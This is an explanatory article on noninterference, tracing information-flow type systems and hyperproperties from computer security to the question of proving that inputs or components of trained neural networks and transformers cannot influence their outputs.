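# Proving that parts of a neural network cannot influence its output

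## What it means for part of a model to have no influence

A computer system satisfies noninterference when changing one chosen part of the input, with everything else held fixed, never changes a chosen part of the output. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the property in 1982 for machines that handle both classified and unclassified data, and later researchers built type systems that prove it for ordinary programs. A neural network is also a program, but most of its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, which tend to connect everything with everything. Several research communities have asked whether a given input, internal part or side channel of a neural network can be proved irrelevant to what the network does, often without using the word noninterference.

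### Networks as graphs of arithmetic

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in small steps. The most common step is a weighted sum, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so networks alternate them with a nonlinear function. Verification work usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU is called a neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the inputs vary.

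The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats a network as a directed graph without loops, where each node is an operation and each edge shows which result feeds which operation. In deep-learning software, this is called the computation graph. A node's activation is the number it produces on a particular input. In a fully connected, or dense, layer, every neuron takes every activation of the previous layer as input, so a path runs from each input to each output and the graph alone cannot rule out any influence.

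Most language models are transformers, which add residual connections and attention. A residual (or skip) connection carries values past a block of computation and adds them to the block's output. The vector at any layer therefore equals the original representation of the input plus everything that the blocks so far have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention moves information between positions in a text. For each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The network computes these weights afresh for every text, so how much one word affects another depends on the words themselves.

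### A claim about pairs of runs

Write x for the part of the input that may matter and s for the part that should not, the source. The source has no influence on the network f when

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair s₁, s₂.

No single run can violate this property, because a violation is a pair of runs that agree on x, differ in s and produce different outputs. The same definition works for an internal component, such as a neuron or an attention head, if the two runs have the same input and differ in that component's activation.

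People want such proofs for different reasons. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), s is the secret part of an input, and the concern is that the output could leak it. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) extends the idea to systems that draw on many people's data and answer partly at random. Under its definition, if two datasets agree on everything a group of users may read, those users must get each possible answer with the same probability from both. In *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), s is race, gender or age, and the formula above, unchanged, defines individual fairness over a whole domain of inputs.

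Other uses concern the inside of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training language models so that a chosen body of knowledge settles in designated parameters, which the developer then deletes; the experiments removed Spanish, or biology learned from Wikipedia, from models of 64 and 254 million parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) aims to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts, sub-networks of a larger model. Anyone who cuts out such a part would like to know that the model's other behaviour never depended on it. (Whether the remaining parts still hold what the deleted one held is a separate worry, and probably a harder one.)

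Explanations of a model's behaviour also depend on this property. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are subgraphs of the computation graph that account for how a model does some task. Proposing a circuit implies that the parts left out don't influence how the model does that task. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) puts the claim in a provable form by requiring the circuit's output to stay close to the full model's when the parts outside the circuit are fixed or varied in a stated way.

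### A small network whose paths cancel

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one skip connection:

f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − s

For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is z, because one of the two terms is always zero. The neurons together therefore give x + s, and the skip connection subtracts s, so f(x, s) = x. For example, at x = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the output is 1.1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.3.

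So s has no influence, exactly and for all inputs, even though three paths lead from s to the output, all with nonzero weights. Removing only the skip connection would change the output to x + s. A method that checks only whether a path exists will never certify that s has no influence here, because detecting the cancellation requires the values of the weights.

It is also a fragile arrangement. Suppose training had landed on 0.99 for the last weight where exact cancellation needs 1. Then

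f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − 0.99s = x + 0.01s,

and the exact claim is false. Learned weights have no particular reason to cancel to the last digit, so the perturbed network is the more realistic of the two.

### What a claim has to specify

Whether the perturbed network counts as free of influence depends on the definition used. Wurm calls exact noninterference "the wrong specification for a trained model", arguing that if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the test, typically by a margin too small to matter. The obvious fix is to allow a tolerance δ, the largest change in the output that still counts as no influence. If s is between 0 and 1, the perturbed network meets a tolerance of 0.01 but no smaller one. If s can be any number, the network meets no tolerance, because the change in the output grows without limit as the change in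 s grows. For example, moving s from 0 to 1,000 moves the output by 10.

Often, though, people use only a decision based on the output. A lender's model produces a score, but the applicant hears only yes or no. Suppose the answer is yes when the output exceeds 0.5, and s is between 0 and 1. An applicant with x = 0.495 scores 0.495 if s = 0 and 0.505 if s = 1, so s determines the answer. This happens exactly when x is in (0.49, 0.5]; for any other x, s does not affect the decision. Limiting how much s can change the output therefore does not guarantee the same decision near the threshold. Even when s cannot change the decision, it can still change the output. If x is between 2 and 3 and s is between 0 and 100, s can move the output by 1, but the answer is always yes.

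The strip is narrow enough that random tests can easily miss it. If we draw 100 random values of x between 0 and 1 and try both s = 0 and s = 1 at each, the chance that none of them lands in the strip is about 37% (0.99 to the power 100). With 0.9999 in place of 0.99, that chance rises to 99%. Hadad and colleagues raise the same objection to checking a circuit on sampled inputs, because a circuit that agrees with the model at finitely many points can disagree after a small change of input. They ask for agreement across a continuous region.

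A single strip anywhere in the input space falsifies a decision-level claim about the whole space, which may partly explain why attempts to verify such claims have had poor results. Zhang and Sun cite a 2023 study in which Biswas and Rajan tried to verify individual fairness for 25 classifiers. The study refuted it for 19, reached no answer for 6 and confirmed it for none.

The third thing to settle is the domain, the set of inputs for which the claim is supposed to hold. For x between 0 and 0.49 and s between 0 and 1, the perturbed network's decision is provably independent of s. A claim that is false on a wide domain can be true on a narrower one. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) therefore splits the input space into small pieces, because on each piece, many neurons can be removed that could not be removed overall.

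Large language models show the same dependence, though the evidence falls well short of proof. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, set attention heads to zero when a simple score, such as the size of the head's output, marked them as inactive. Across 14 models, more than 12% of heads on average could be zeroed while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. But the heads selected changed from one input to the next. The paper also describes earlier work on three heads of Llama-2-7B, where the effect of zeroing a head on prediction error could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A proof would need a more precise description of the texts it covers than "Wikipedia-like text". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* is one source for the view that writing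 the specification is harder than verifying it.

### Inactive components and powerless ones

In the original network, with x and s restricted to values between 0 and 1, the incoming sum of the neuron ReLU(−x − s) is never positive, so its activation is 0 on every input in this domain. Deleting the neuron therefore changes no output. But its outgoing weight is still −1, so forcing its activation to 5 would lower the output from x to x − 5.

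This neuron is inactive on the domain. Its activation never varies, so it carries no information about the input. A component is powerless if its activation could take any value without changing the output, and this neuron is far from powerless. The claim that it "does not matter" is therefore true only if it means that the neuron is inactive, not that it is powerless.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) formally defines causally disconnected and dormant directions in activation space. A direction is causally disconnected if setting the activation along it to any value leaves the model's output unchanged. It is dormant if substituting values from other ordinary inputs almost never makes a difference, but some other value would make a large one. The paper's toy example has three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which hold x, 0 and x and enter the output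 with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the network returns x through h₃ alone. Unit h₁ is causally disconnected even though it holds the whole input, because its output weight is 0. Unit h₂ is dormant because it is 0 for every input, but setting it to 3 would raise the output by 6.

Directions with no influence are common in real models, even where every neuron has some influence. Makelov and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, therefore cannot affect anything later in the model.

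Inactivity is enough for shrinking a network, provided that inputs stay inside the domain. Outside it, at x = −1 and s = 0, the neuron above fires with value 1, and deleting it changes the output from −1 to 0. Protecting against hardware faults, or against an attacker who can write to activations directly, requires powerlessness. For privacy, it also matters who can access the activations, because a unit like h₁ may hold an entire secret even if it leaks none of it through the output.

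Hadad and colleagues define a guarantee between the two. They let the activations outside a circuit take any values that the full model can produce on some input in the domain, but no others. For the inactive neuron above, the only such value is 0, so the guarantee holds. It does not cover forcing the neuron to 5.

Claims about single components also do not simply add up to claims about groups of components. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit of yes/no values whose six parts combine by exclusive-or, an operation under which two equal values cancel. Two of the parts both compute x₁. Removing either one makes the output wrong for some inputs, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Someone who tested these two parts one at a time would conclude that each is indispensable. Similarly, in the running example, cutting any one of the three paths from s has an effect, even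 though s itself has none.

### Kinds of evidence

Complexity theory can show how hard it is to decide these claims in general, but not whether any of them is true of a particular model. The other kinds of evidence apply to particular models, though some can establish more than others.

| Kind of evidence | Strongest claim it can support | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs read off the model's structure | The source cannot affect the output at all | All inputs and any weights, provided no path connects source and output |
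| Solver proofs about trained weights | No effect: exact, within a tolerance, or on the decision | Every input in a stated domain, for one set of weights |
| Numerical bounds | The output changes by at most a stated amount | Usually a stated domain, for one set of weights |
| Intervention experiments | An influence exists, or none appeared | The inputs and replacement values tried |
| Measurements on deployed systems | An influence exists | The system and conditions measured |

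## Noninterference and information-flow type systems in computer security

Earlier work on computer security had tended to define security by the mechanism that enforces it, such as a table of who may read which file. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, separated the policy from the mechanism. They model a system as a machine with users, commands, states and outputs. A history w is a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. For a group of users G, write p(w) for the same history with all of G's commands deleted. G does not interfere with another user u if

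output to u after w = output to u after p(w), for every history w.

So u sees exactly what u would have seen if G had never used the machine. The definition can also apply to particular commands instead of particular users. In one of their examples, the commands create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with u, and F did not exist at the start, then the system always reports to u that F does not exist, whatever anyone has since done with it.

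Noninterference can be stated in terms of either deleting or changing G's commands. If the histories w and v differ only in G's commands, deleting those commands from both leaves the same history. Under noninterference, the deletions don't affect the output to u, so that output is the same after w as after v. This is again the condition f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂), with G's commands as the source s and everyone else's as x.

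Nobody can check every history one at a time. The usual remedy is an "unwinding" theorem, which reduces the claim to facts about single commands. In the version that Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents, the person doing the proof first decides when two states look alike to u. Three conditions must then hold:

- u's commands produce the same output in any two states that look alike to u.
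- Any command, applied to two states that look alike to u, leads to two states that look alike to u.
- A command from G leaves the machine in a state that looks to u like the one before it.

The three conditions imply noninterference by induction on the length of the history. For example, suppose a machine has two counters, a and b, where G can only add to a, and u can add to b and read it. If two states count as alike for u when they have the same b, all three conditions hold. If u also has a command that copies a into b, the second condition fails, because the states (a = 1, b = 0) and (a = 2, b = 0) are alike before the copy and different after it. Rushby also proves that a suitable notion of "alike" exists for every secure system, so the method is complete in principle, although someone still has to find the right notion.

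In *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), McLean points out that the definition of noninterference assumes a deterministic system and protects only secret *inputs*. For example, a key generator that turns a public seed into a secret key would satisfy noninterference even if it printed every key on a public channel, because it has no secret input.

McLean also describes a system that copies each value into a secret audit log before writing it to a public file. The log predicts the file perfectly, but nothing has leaked, because the file does not get its value from the log. A violation requires the source to be a cause of the output, not just correlated with it.

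### Labels on data

Researchers usually define noninterference for programs by comparing two runs. In *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, Smith marks every variable as low (L, public) or high (H, secret). A program satisfies noninterference if, whenever two starting memories agree on all the L variables and both runs finish, the final memories also agree on those variables. In the examples below, l is a public variable and h is a secret one.

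The labels come from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels with an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, the lowest label that is at least as high as both. Data may move from one label to another only if the second is at least as high as the first. A value computed from several others gets the least upper bound of their labels. With only L and H, one secret input makes the result secret. A richer lattice might use sets of people as labels, so a value computed from Alice's and Bob's data is labeled {Alice, Bob}.

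The same approach can protect against tampering. If "untrusted" ranks above "trusted", the rule that data may only move upwards keeps untrusted data from reaching trusted variables. Requiring a lattice also has a computational benefit, because programmers would like to label a few variables and have a tool infer the rest. Smith notes that this inference is efficient over a lattice but NP-complete over an arbitrary ordering.

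Why not just attach the labels while the program runs? Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work, explain the difficulty with a program like this one:

`l := 0; if h = 1 then l := 1 else skip`

Suppose a secret h is either 0 or 1, and a program assigns to a public variable l only inside a branch that it takes when h is 1. A run-time monitor can catch that assignment. When h is 0, there is no assignment to catch, but the final value l = 0 still reveals h because it shows that the program skipped the branch.

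A monitor can close the gap by treating everything after the branch as secret. But then labels only rise as the program runs, and its results end up with labels too high for their intended use, a problem Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep. Dorothy and Peter Denning observed in 1977 that analysing the program text in advance avoids much of this problem, because the analysis can cover both branches.

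### The type system of Volpano, Smith and Irvine

The Dennings argued only informally that their analysis was correct. In 1996, Volpano, Smith and Irvine recast it as a type system in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* and proved that every program the system accepts satisfies noninterference. Their type system stops secrets from reaching public variables, much as an ordinary one stops a programmer from adding a number to a sentence.

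In the original notation, each command has a type that sets a floor on the labels of the variables it assigns to. Sabelfeld and Myers give an equivalent version that is easier to follow. It uses a label for the program counter, written pc, which records what someone could learn just from knowing that execution has reached the current line. At the start of the program, pc is L. The rules are:

- **Expressions.** A constant has label L. A compound expression has the least upper bound of the labels of its variables.
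- **Assignment.** `x := e` is acceptable if the label of x is at least as high as both the label of e and pc.
- **Conditionals.** `if e then c₁ else c₂` is acceptable if both branches are acceptable after raising pc to the least upper bound of pc and the label of e.
- **Loops.** The body of `while e do c` must meet the same condition as a branch.
- **Sequences.** `c₁; c₂` is acceptable if both parts are acceptable under the current pc.

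The program `l := h + 1` has an explicit flow from h to l. The expression `h + 1` contains h, so its label is H. The assignment rule requires the label of l to be at least H, but it is L, so the checker rejects the program. The checker accepts `h := l + 1` because public data may move into a secret variable.

An implicit flow involves no copying at all:

`if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0`

Both assignments use constants, so each would pass the type check on its own. But the condition `h = 1` has label H, which raises pc to H inside the branches. The assignment rule then requires the label of l to be at least H, and the program fails the check because l's label is lower. If a second secret variable, k, replaces l, the program passes.

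After the conditional, pc drops back to L. The checker therefore accepts

`(if h = 1 then k := 1 else k := 0); l := 5`

because the last assignment happens whichever branch was taken. A run-time monitor that kept everything after the branch secret would have objected.

### Why the rules are sound

The proof depends on two lemmas. The first, Simple Security, is that an expression with label L reads only L variables. The second, Confinement, is that a command that type-checks under pc = H assigns only to H variables. Both follow from checking each typing rule.

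Now start an accepted program in two memories that agree on the L variables, and assume that both runs finish. The claim is that the memories still agree on the L variables at the end. The argument is an induction on the length of the run:

- An assignment to an H variable leaves the L variables alone. If the assigned variable is L, the rule forces the expression to be L, so by Simple Security it reads only variables on which the two memories agree. Both runs compute the same value.
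- If the condition of an `if` is L, both runs evaluate it to the same result and take the same branch, and the induction hypothesis covers the branch. If it is H, the runs may take different branches. Each branch passed under pc = H, though, so by Confinement neither changes an L variable.
- A loop with an L condition either stops in both runs or goes round once more in both. With an H condition, the two runs may go round different numbers of times, but the body never changes an L variable.
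- For a sequence, the argument applies to each part in turn.

The proof is by induction on the length of the run because, after one iteration of a loop, the same loop still has to be executed, so the remaining program is no shorter.

Some earlier proofs used a modified account of execution, in which every value carries a security tag that the program updates as it runs, and showed that the analysis agreed with the tags. Volpano and colleagues object that these proofs don't establish that the tags are right. Their own theorem is about ordinary execution, without tags, and it justifies a rule that would otherwise look wrong. Suppose a program branches on a secret and creates a temporary public variable y, equal to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Information flows from the secret to y. The flow is harmless because y exists only inside the branch, where the program may not assign to any longer-lived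 public variable, so the type system accepts it.

The proof also depends on which features the language has. If the language includes a random-number generator, the theorem fails for the assignment `l := rand()`, even though it involves no secret, because two runs from the same memory can end with different values of `l`.

### Harmless programs that the rules reject

Soundness has a price. The program

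`l := h; l := 0`

always ends with l = 0 and satisfies noninterference. The type system rejects it anyway, because the first assignment is unacceptable on its own and the rules never look ahead to see that the second one overwrites it.

Amtoft and Banerjee's *Information Flow Analysis in Logical Form* presents a logic that accepts this program, `l := h; l := 0`, by tracking independence at each point in the text. The statement [l # h] means that the current value of l does not depend on the initial value of h. It holds at the start, fails after `l := h`, and holds again after `l := 0` because a constant depends on nothing. The program passes because only the final status matters. The paper also shows that the logic accepts every program that a standard type system for public and secret data accepts.

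Their analysis still rejects `if h then l := 7 else l := 7`, and it cannot prove that l is independent of h after `l := h − h`. To accept these programs, a method has to work out the values, not just trace which variables contribute to which. It would also need the values to accept the earlier network whose paths from s cancel, because a type system gives a weighted sum the highest label among its inputs.

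No amount of ingenuity would remove every false rejection. Sabelfeld and Myers sketch the reason. Let c be any program that uses only public variables, and let l be a public variable that c does not mention. Consider

`if h = 0 then (c; l := 1) else skip`

starting with l = 0. If c finishes on some input, then l ends as 1 when h = 0 and stays at 0 otherwise, which is a leak. If c never finishes on any input, no completed run reaches `l := 1`, and the program satisfies noninterference, which here compares only runs that finish. Deciding noninterference exactly would therefore mean deciding whether an arbitrary program runs forever on every input, and no algorithm can do that. A checker that always gives an answer and never approves a leaky program has to reject some safe ones.

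This argument applies only to languages in which programs can loop forever. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so undecidability is not an obstacle, but the computation required for an exact answer may be.

### Properties of pairs, and how to check them

Most properties that verification tools handle are properties of single runs. For example, each run either obeys the rule "the program never writes to the network after reading a file" or doesn't, and a program satisfies the rule if all its runs obey it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call these trace properties in *Hyperproperties*. Noninterference is not a trace property, as a small example shows.

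Noninterference cannot be expressed as a list of permitted runs. Suppose it could, and let h be 0 or 1. The list would have to include the run "h = 0, output 0", because the harmless program that always outputs 0 has that run. Likewise, it would have to include "h = 1, output 1", because the program that always outputs 1 has that run. But the program that outputs h has only these two runs, so it would pass even though it leaks h completely.

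Noninterference is a property of a system's whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a property a hyperproperty, which they define as a collection of permitted sets of runs. Removing behaviours from a system can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break a trace property. They describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h, with the choice left open. Whatever h is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about h. An implementation that always outputs h has only behaviours that the original allowed, but it reveals the secret every time.

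Fortunately, two runs are enough to expose a violation in a deterministic program. This suggests a trick: run two copies of the program and treat them as one. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, give the method its name. Take a program P and make a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name, so that l becomes l′ and h becomes h′. Then verify an ordinary claim about the combined program `P; P′`:

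if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever h and h′ are.

For the program that the type system wrongly rejected, the combination is

`l := h; l := 0; l′ := h′; l′ := 0`

At the end, l and l′ are both 0, so the claim holds. It also holds for `l := h − h`, since both copies compute 0. A verifier that handles arithmetic can prove these claims without any rules specific to security. For the leaky program `l := h`, it can produce a counterexample such as h = 0 and h′ = 1, which shows the leak because l and l′ end with different values.

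This precision makes verification harder. The program is twice as long, and for each loop the verifier needs a statement relating the two copies that stays true on every iteration. Finding such statements has often taken an expert working with an interactive theorem prover, whereas a type checker makes a quick pass over the program's text.

Clarkson and Schneider generalise the construction to any property whose violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. Checking such a property reduces to checking an ordinary property of k copies of the system run side by side. Their example is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. Showing a violation can take k runs, because each run might output only one share.

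Some versions of noninterference for nondeterministic systems fall outside this scheme. They require that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. No finite set of observations can refute this requirement, because the missing run might be observed later.

Self-composition works for designs as well as code. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider uses it so that existing tools for checking high-level industrial designs can also verify hyperproperties.

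### Permitting some influence on purpose

Smith concedes in a survey that a great deal of research on information-flow analysis had so far had little practical effect. Smith attributes this partly to the languages, although two mature implementations already existed, Flow Caml and the Java extension Jif. The larger problem, according to Smith, is that noninterference forbids things that useful programs have to do.

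A password checker is the standard example of a useful program that violates noninterference. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN, and the program compares it with a guess and sets a public variable to "yes" or "no". The result depends on the PIN, and even a "no" cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 9,999. This is true of any working password checker, so none can satisfy noninterference. Encryption and published census totals also violate it, because an encrypted message depends on the original and the totals depend on individual answers.

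The usual remedy is declassification, an explicit instruction that lowers the label of a value. For example, a programmer writes `declassify(guess = pin)` to make the result of the comparison public. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues describe the challenge in *Report on safe information release* as distinguishing intended releases from unintended leaks. This is hard to do by judging each instruction separately. A loop could try every number from 0 to 9,999 against the PIN and store the one that matches in a public variable. Each comparison is an authorised release, but together they reveal the PIN.

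Declassification also weakens what the type system proves. In analyses that guard against tampering, the corresponding instruction marks untrusted data as trusted. Volpano and colleagues observe that this instruction rules out their soundness theorem and makes it quite difficult to say what the analysis guarantees.

Sabelfeld and Myers describe several attempts to recover a guarantee. Zdancewic and Myers require that an attacker who can affect the system learns no more than one who only watches it. Volpano and Smith built a type system that allows password queries and proved that no accepted program can leak a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length, except with negligible probability. This result offers much less protection for a four-digit PIN, which can be guessed within 10,000 attempts, than for a long cryptographic key. Other researchers allow limited leakage, usually measured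 in bits.

A different relaxation allows information to flow only along specified routes. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. Unencrypted messages arrive on the Red side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass because the network needs to read them, and both parts leave on the Black side. The policy allows Red to influence Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

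The 1982 definition cannot express this policy because the policy is intransitive. Red may influence the encryption unit, and the encryption unit may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. If the definition is used to forbid Red from interfering with Black, deleting all of Red's commands must leave Black's outputs unchanged, so the device would never transmit a message. Allowing Red to interfere with Black would permit direct contact.

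Haigh and Young solved this by deleting fewer commands. A command from Red stays in the history if the encryption unit or the bypass acts after it, because the information could then have travelled by an approved route. Deleting Red's other commands must make no difference to Black. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's own unwinding theorem was wrong, derived one for this definition, and checked its proof by machine.

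The guarantee covers only the routes that information can take. An encryption unit that passed every message through unencrypted would still satisfy the policy, so someone has to verify separately that the unit encrypts.

### Observers who see more than the final values

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues compares final values in runs that finish. An observer may notice more than that. For example, the program

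`while h ≠ 0 do skip`

assigns to nothing, so the type system accepts it. But it finishes only if h is 0, and anyone who can tell whether it has finished learns whether h is 0.

Many users might tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no fact per run, but a program that produces output as it runs can leak much more. For example, a program could print 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enter an endless loop as soon as the number printed equals h, so that the last number printed is the secret. The standard rules also permit this program, because it prints outside any branch that depends on h, and the endless loop doesn't assign to any variable.

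*Termination-sensitive* noninterference also requires that changing the secret not affect whether the program finishes. Volpano and Smith enforce this by banning loops with secret conditions and loops inside branches that depend on a secret, which rules out many ordinary programs.

A program that makes random choices can leak a secret even when the set of possible results is the same for every secret. Smith reports an example of McLean's in which two threads run concurrently, and a coin flip decides which goes first. One thread copies a secret between 1 and 100 into l. The other sets l to a random number in the same range. Any final value from 1 to 100 is possible whatever the secret is, but l equals the secret with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability only 1/200. A few runs would reveal the secret. *Probabilistic* noninterference therefore requires that changing the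 secret leave the probability distribution of the public results unchanged.

A program's running time can also leak secrets. *Timing-sensitive* noninterference requires the program to take the same number of steps whatever the secret is. Agat's method pads each branch of a secret-dependent conditional with a dummy copy of the other branch, so that both take equally long.

Two runs with the same number of steps can still take different amounts of time. Smith adapts another example from Agat, a program that repeatedly updates one of two arrays, depending on the secret, and then updates the first. The program does the same amount of work either way, but on a Sparc server with a 16-kilobyte data cache, it took twice as long when the secret was 0. In that case it alternated between two arrays that did not fit in the cache together; otherwise, it kept updating the same one. A proof based on counting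 steps does not account for this difference, because its model of the machine has no cache. Programmers who write the constant-time code that cryptographic software relies on have to deal with such effects directly.

### A larger program, and what its guarantee assumes

The type-system approach has also worked on larger programs. Askarov and Sabelfeld used Jif to implement "mental poker", a cryptographic protocol that lets people play cards over a network without a trusted dealer. The program has about 4,500 lines, according to Smith. It is a demanding test of the approach because the players don't trust each other and each has cards to hide.

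The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The program contains declassification instructions, including some that treat encrypted secrets as public. The type checker does not verify that these releases are safe or that the encryption is strong enough to justify them. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that relying on a compiler for security also means trusting its type checker and code generator, since an error in either could allow a leak. They add that Jif lets programs compute labels at run time, a feature for which nobody had proved noninterference as of 2003.

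## What happens when information-flow types are applied to dense trained layers

A neural network with fixed weights is easy to type-check. It has no loops, and its only branches are inside the ReLUs. Each branch is public or secret depending on the value the ReLU acts on. The weights are constants, so they are public (label L). The result therefore depends on how labels pass through weighted sums.

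### A typing rule for one layer

A dense layer computes y = Wx + b, so its i-th output is

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ.

In the type system that Sabelfeld and Myers present, an expression is public only if no secret variable occurs in it. Since we know the weights before the network runs, we can be slightly more generous and ignore any term whose weight is exactly zero. This gives the rule

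label(yᵢ) = the join of label(xⱼ) over all j with Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0,

where "join" is another name for the least upper bound. If the labels are sets of inputs, the join is their union. For example, if y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = 3x₂, then y₁ has label {x₁, x₂} and y₂ has label {x₂}. A ReLU leaves the label as it is. The rule is sound because an output with label L uses only values with label L, and those are the same in both runs.

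Engineers already do almost the same calculation to speed up software that computes derivatives, which can skip work when given a list of which outputs depend on which inputs. To find these dependencies, Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, attach a set of inputs to every number and take unions at each operation. An unnecessary entry only slows the computation, while a missing one can make the derivatives wrong, so their tool, like a type checker, includes a dependency when it can't rule it out.

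The tool would still be unsafe for proving noninterference because it tracks derivatives. The derivative of a rounding operation is zero almost everywhere, so the tool drops the input's label at that step even though the rounded number depends on the input.

### How labels spread

The rule helps only if W has exact zeros in the right places, and ordinary training almost never produces any. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) contains a proof that shows why. Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Each step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. The settings where a particular weight is zero form a flat slice with no volume, so training ends there with probability zero.

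The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth nonlinear functions, so it does not cover networks that use ReLU or quantisation. Quantisation rounds weights to a small set of values and can easily round many of them to zero.

Scattered zeros help little, though. Suppose each row of a 768-by-768 matrix has only 28 nonzero weights, so more than 96% of the matrix is zero. After one layer, each value has 28 labels. After two, it can have all 768, since 28 × 28 = 784. If the zeros are in random places, three layers almost certainly give every value every label, while a fully dense network does so in one.

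The checker gives every value every label, and for some claims about language models this is correct. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position of the text. This is nearly the opposite of noninterference, because changing any word always changes that vector. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a continuous model of the weights. Neither result rules out many different prompts leading to the same next word, so a noninterference claim about that word could still be true.

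Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) encountered the same density in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* when they adapted program slicing, which extracts the parts of a program that can affect a chosen value. Almost every neuron affects every output, so an ordinary slice would include nearly the whole network. Their tool instead ranks neurons by comparing each one's activation on an input with its average over the training data, then working backwards from the output and keeping the larger contributions. Image classifiers cut down in this way could exceed 80% accuracy without retraining. This is useful for shrinking a model, but the excluded neurons may still make small contributions, so the slice doesn't prove that they can't influence the output.

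### Influences that cancel

The running example from earlier is

f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − s.

If x has the label L and s has the label H, both neurons get H because their sums include s, and so does the output. This label is sound but useless, because f(x, s) = x. The rule would give the same label to the network without its skip connection, where s does influence the output. Hill and Dalle describe their own rule as "blind to accidental cancellations", such as α − β when α and β are equal.

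Rewriting the network before applying the rule can remove some cancellations. Suppose one layer outputs x + s and s, and the next subtracts the second from the first. The rule labels the result H. But if we multiply the two weight matrices, the combined layer has weight 1 on x and 0 on s, so the result is public. The label therefore depends on how the function is written. *NaN-Propagation* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between the dependencies in code and those in the mathematical function it represents.

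A ReLU between the two layers prevents this multiplication. In the running example, we can instead use the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, but we have no reason to expect such a convenient identity in a large trained network.

Exact cancellation requires weights to balance perfectly, so it is probably not the main source of false alarms in trained models. Inactive neurons also cause false alarms, and these don't depend on exact weights. For example, the rule labels the neuron ReLU(−x − s − 1) as H, even though its output is 0 for all x and s between 0 and 1 and would still be 0 if its weights and bias all changed by 10%.

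Hill and Dalle's tool also has a local mode, which uses the actual values for a given input and drops the label when a ReLU is off. Those labels are valid only near that input. In the running example, the output would still carry the label of s. At x = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the second neuron is off, but s still reaches the output through the first neuron and the skip connection.

### The residual stream and attention

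An ordinary program can remove a secret from a variable by overwriting the variable, as in `l := h; l := 0`. A transformer's blocks only add to the residual stream, the running total they read from, so an entry labeled H keeps that label through every later layer. A block can erase a secret only by cancelling it, which means adding its exact negative.

Attention then carries labels from one position in the text to another. The network gives each position j a score zⱼ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

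weightⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Softmax gives every position a positive weight in exact arithmetic. A position whose score is 20 below another's gets about two billionths of the other's weight, which is still enough to pass on its label.

In attention, a position can influence the result even if the vector it contributes is zero, because its score is part of the softmax denominator. For example, two positions with equal scores each get a weight of 1/2, and adding a third with the same score cuts both weights to 1/3. The exception is positions hidden by the mask that stops each position from reading later ones, because their weights are exactly zero for every text.

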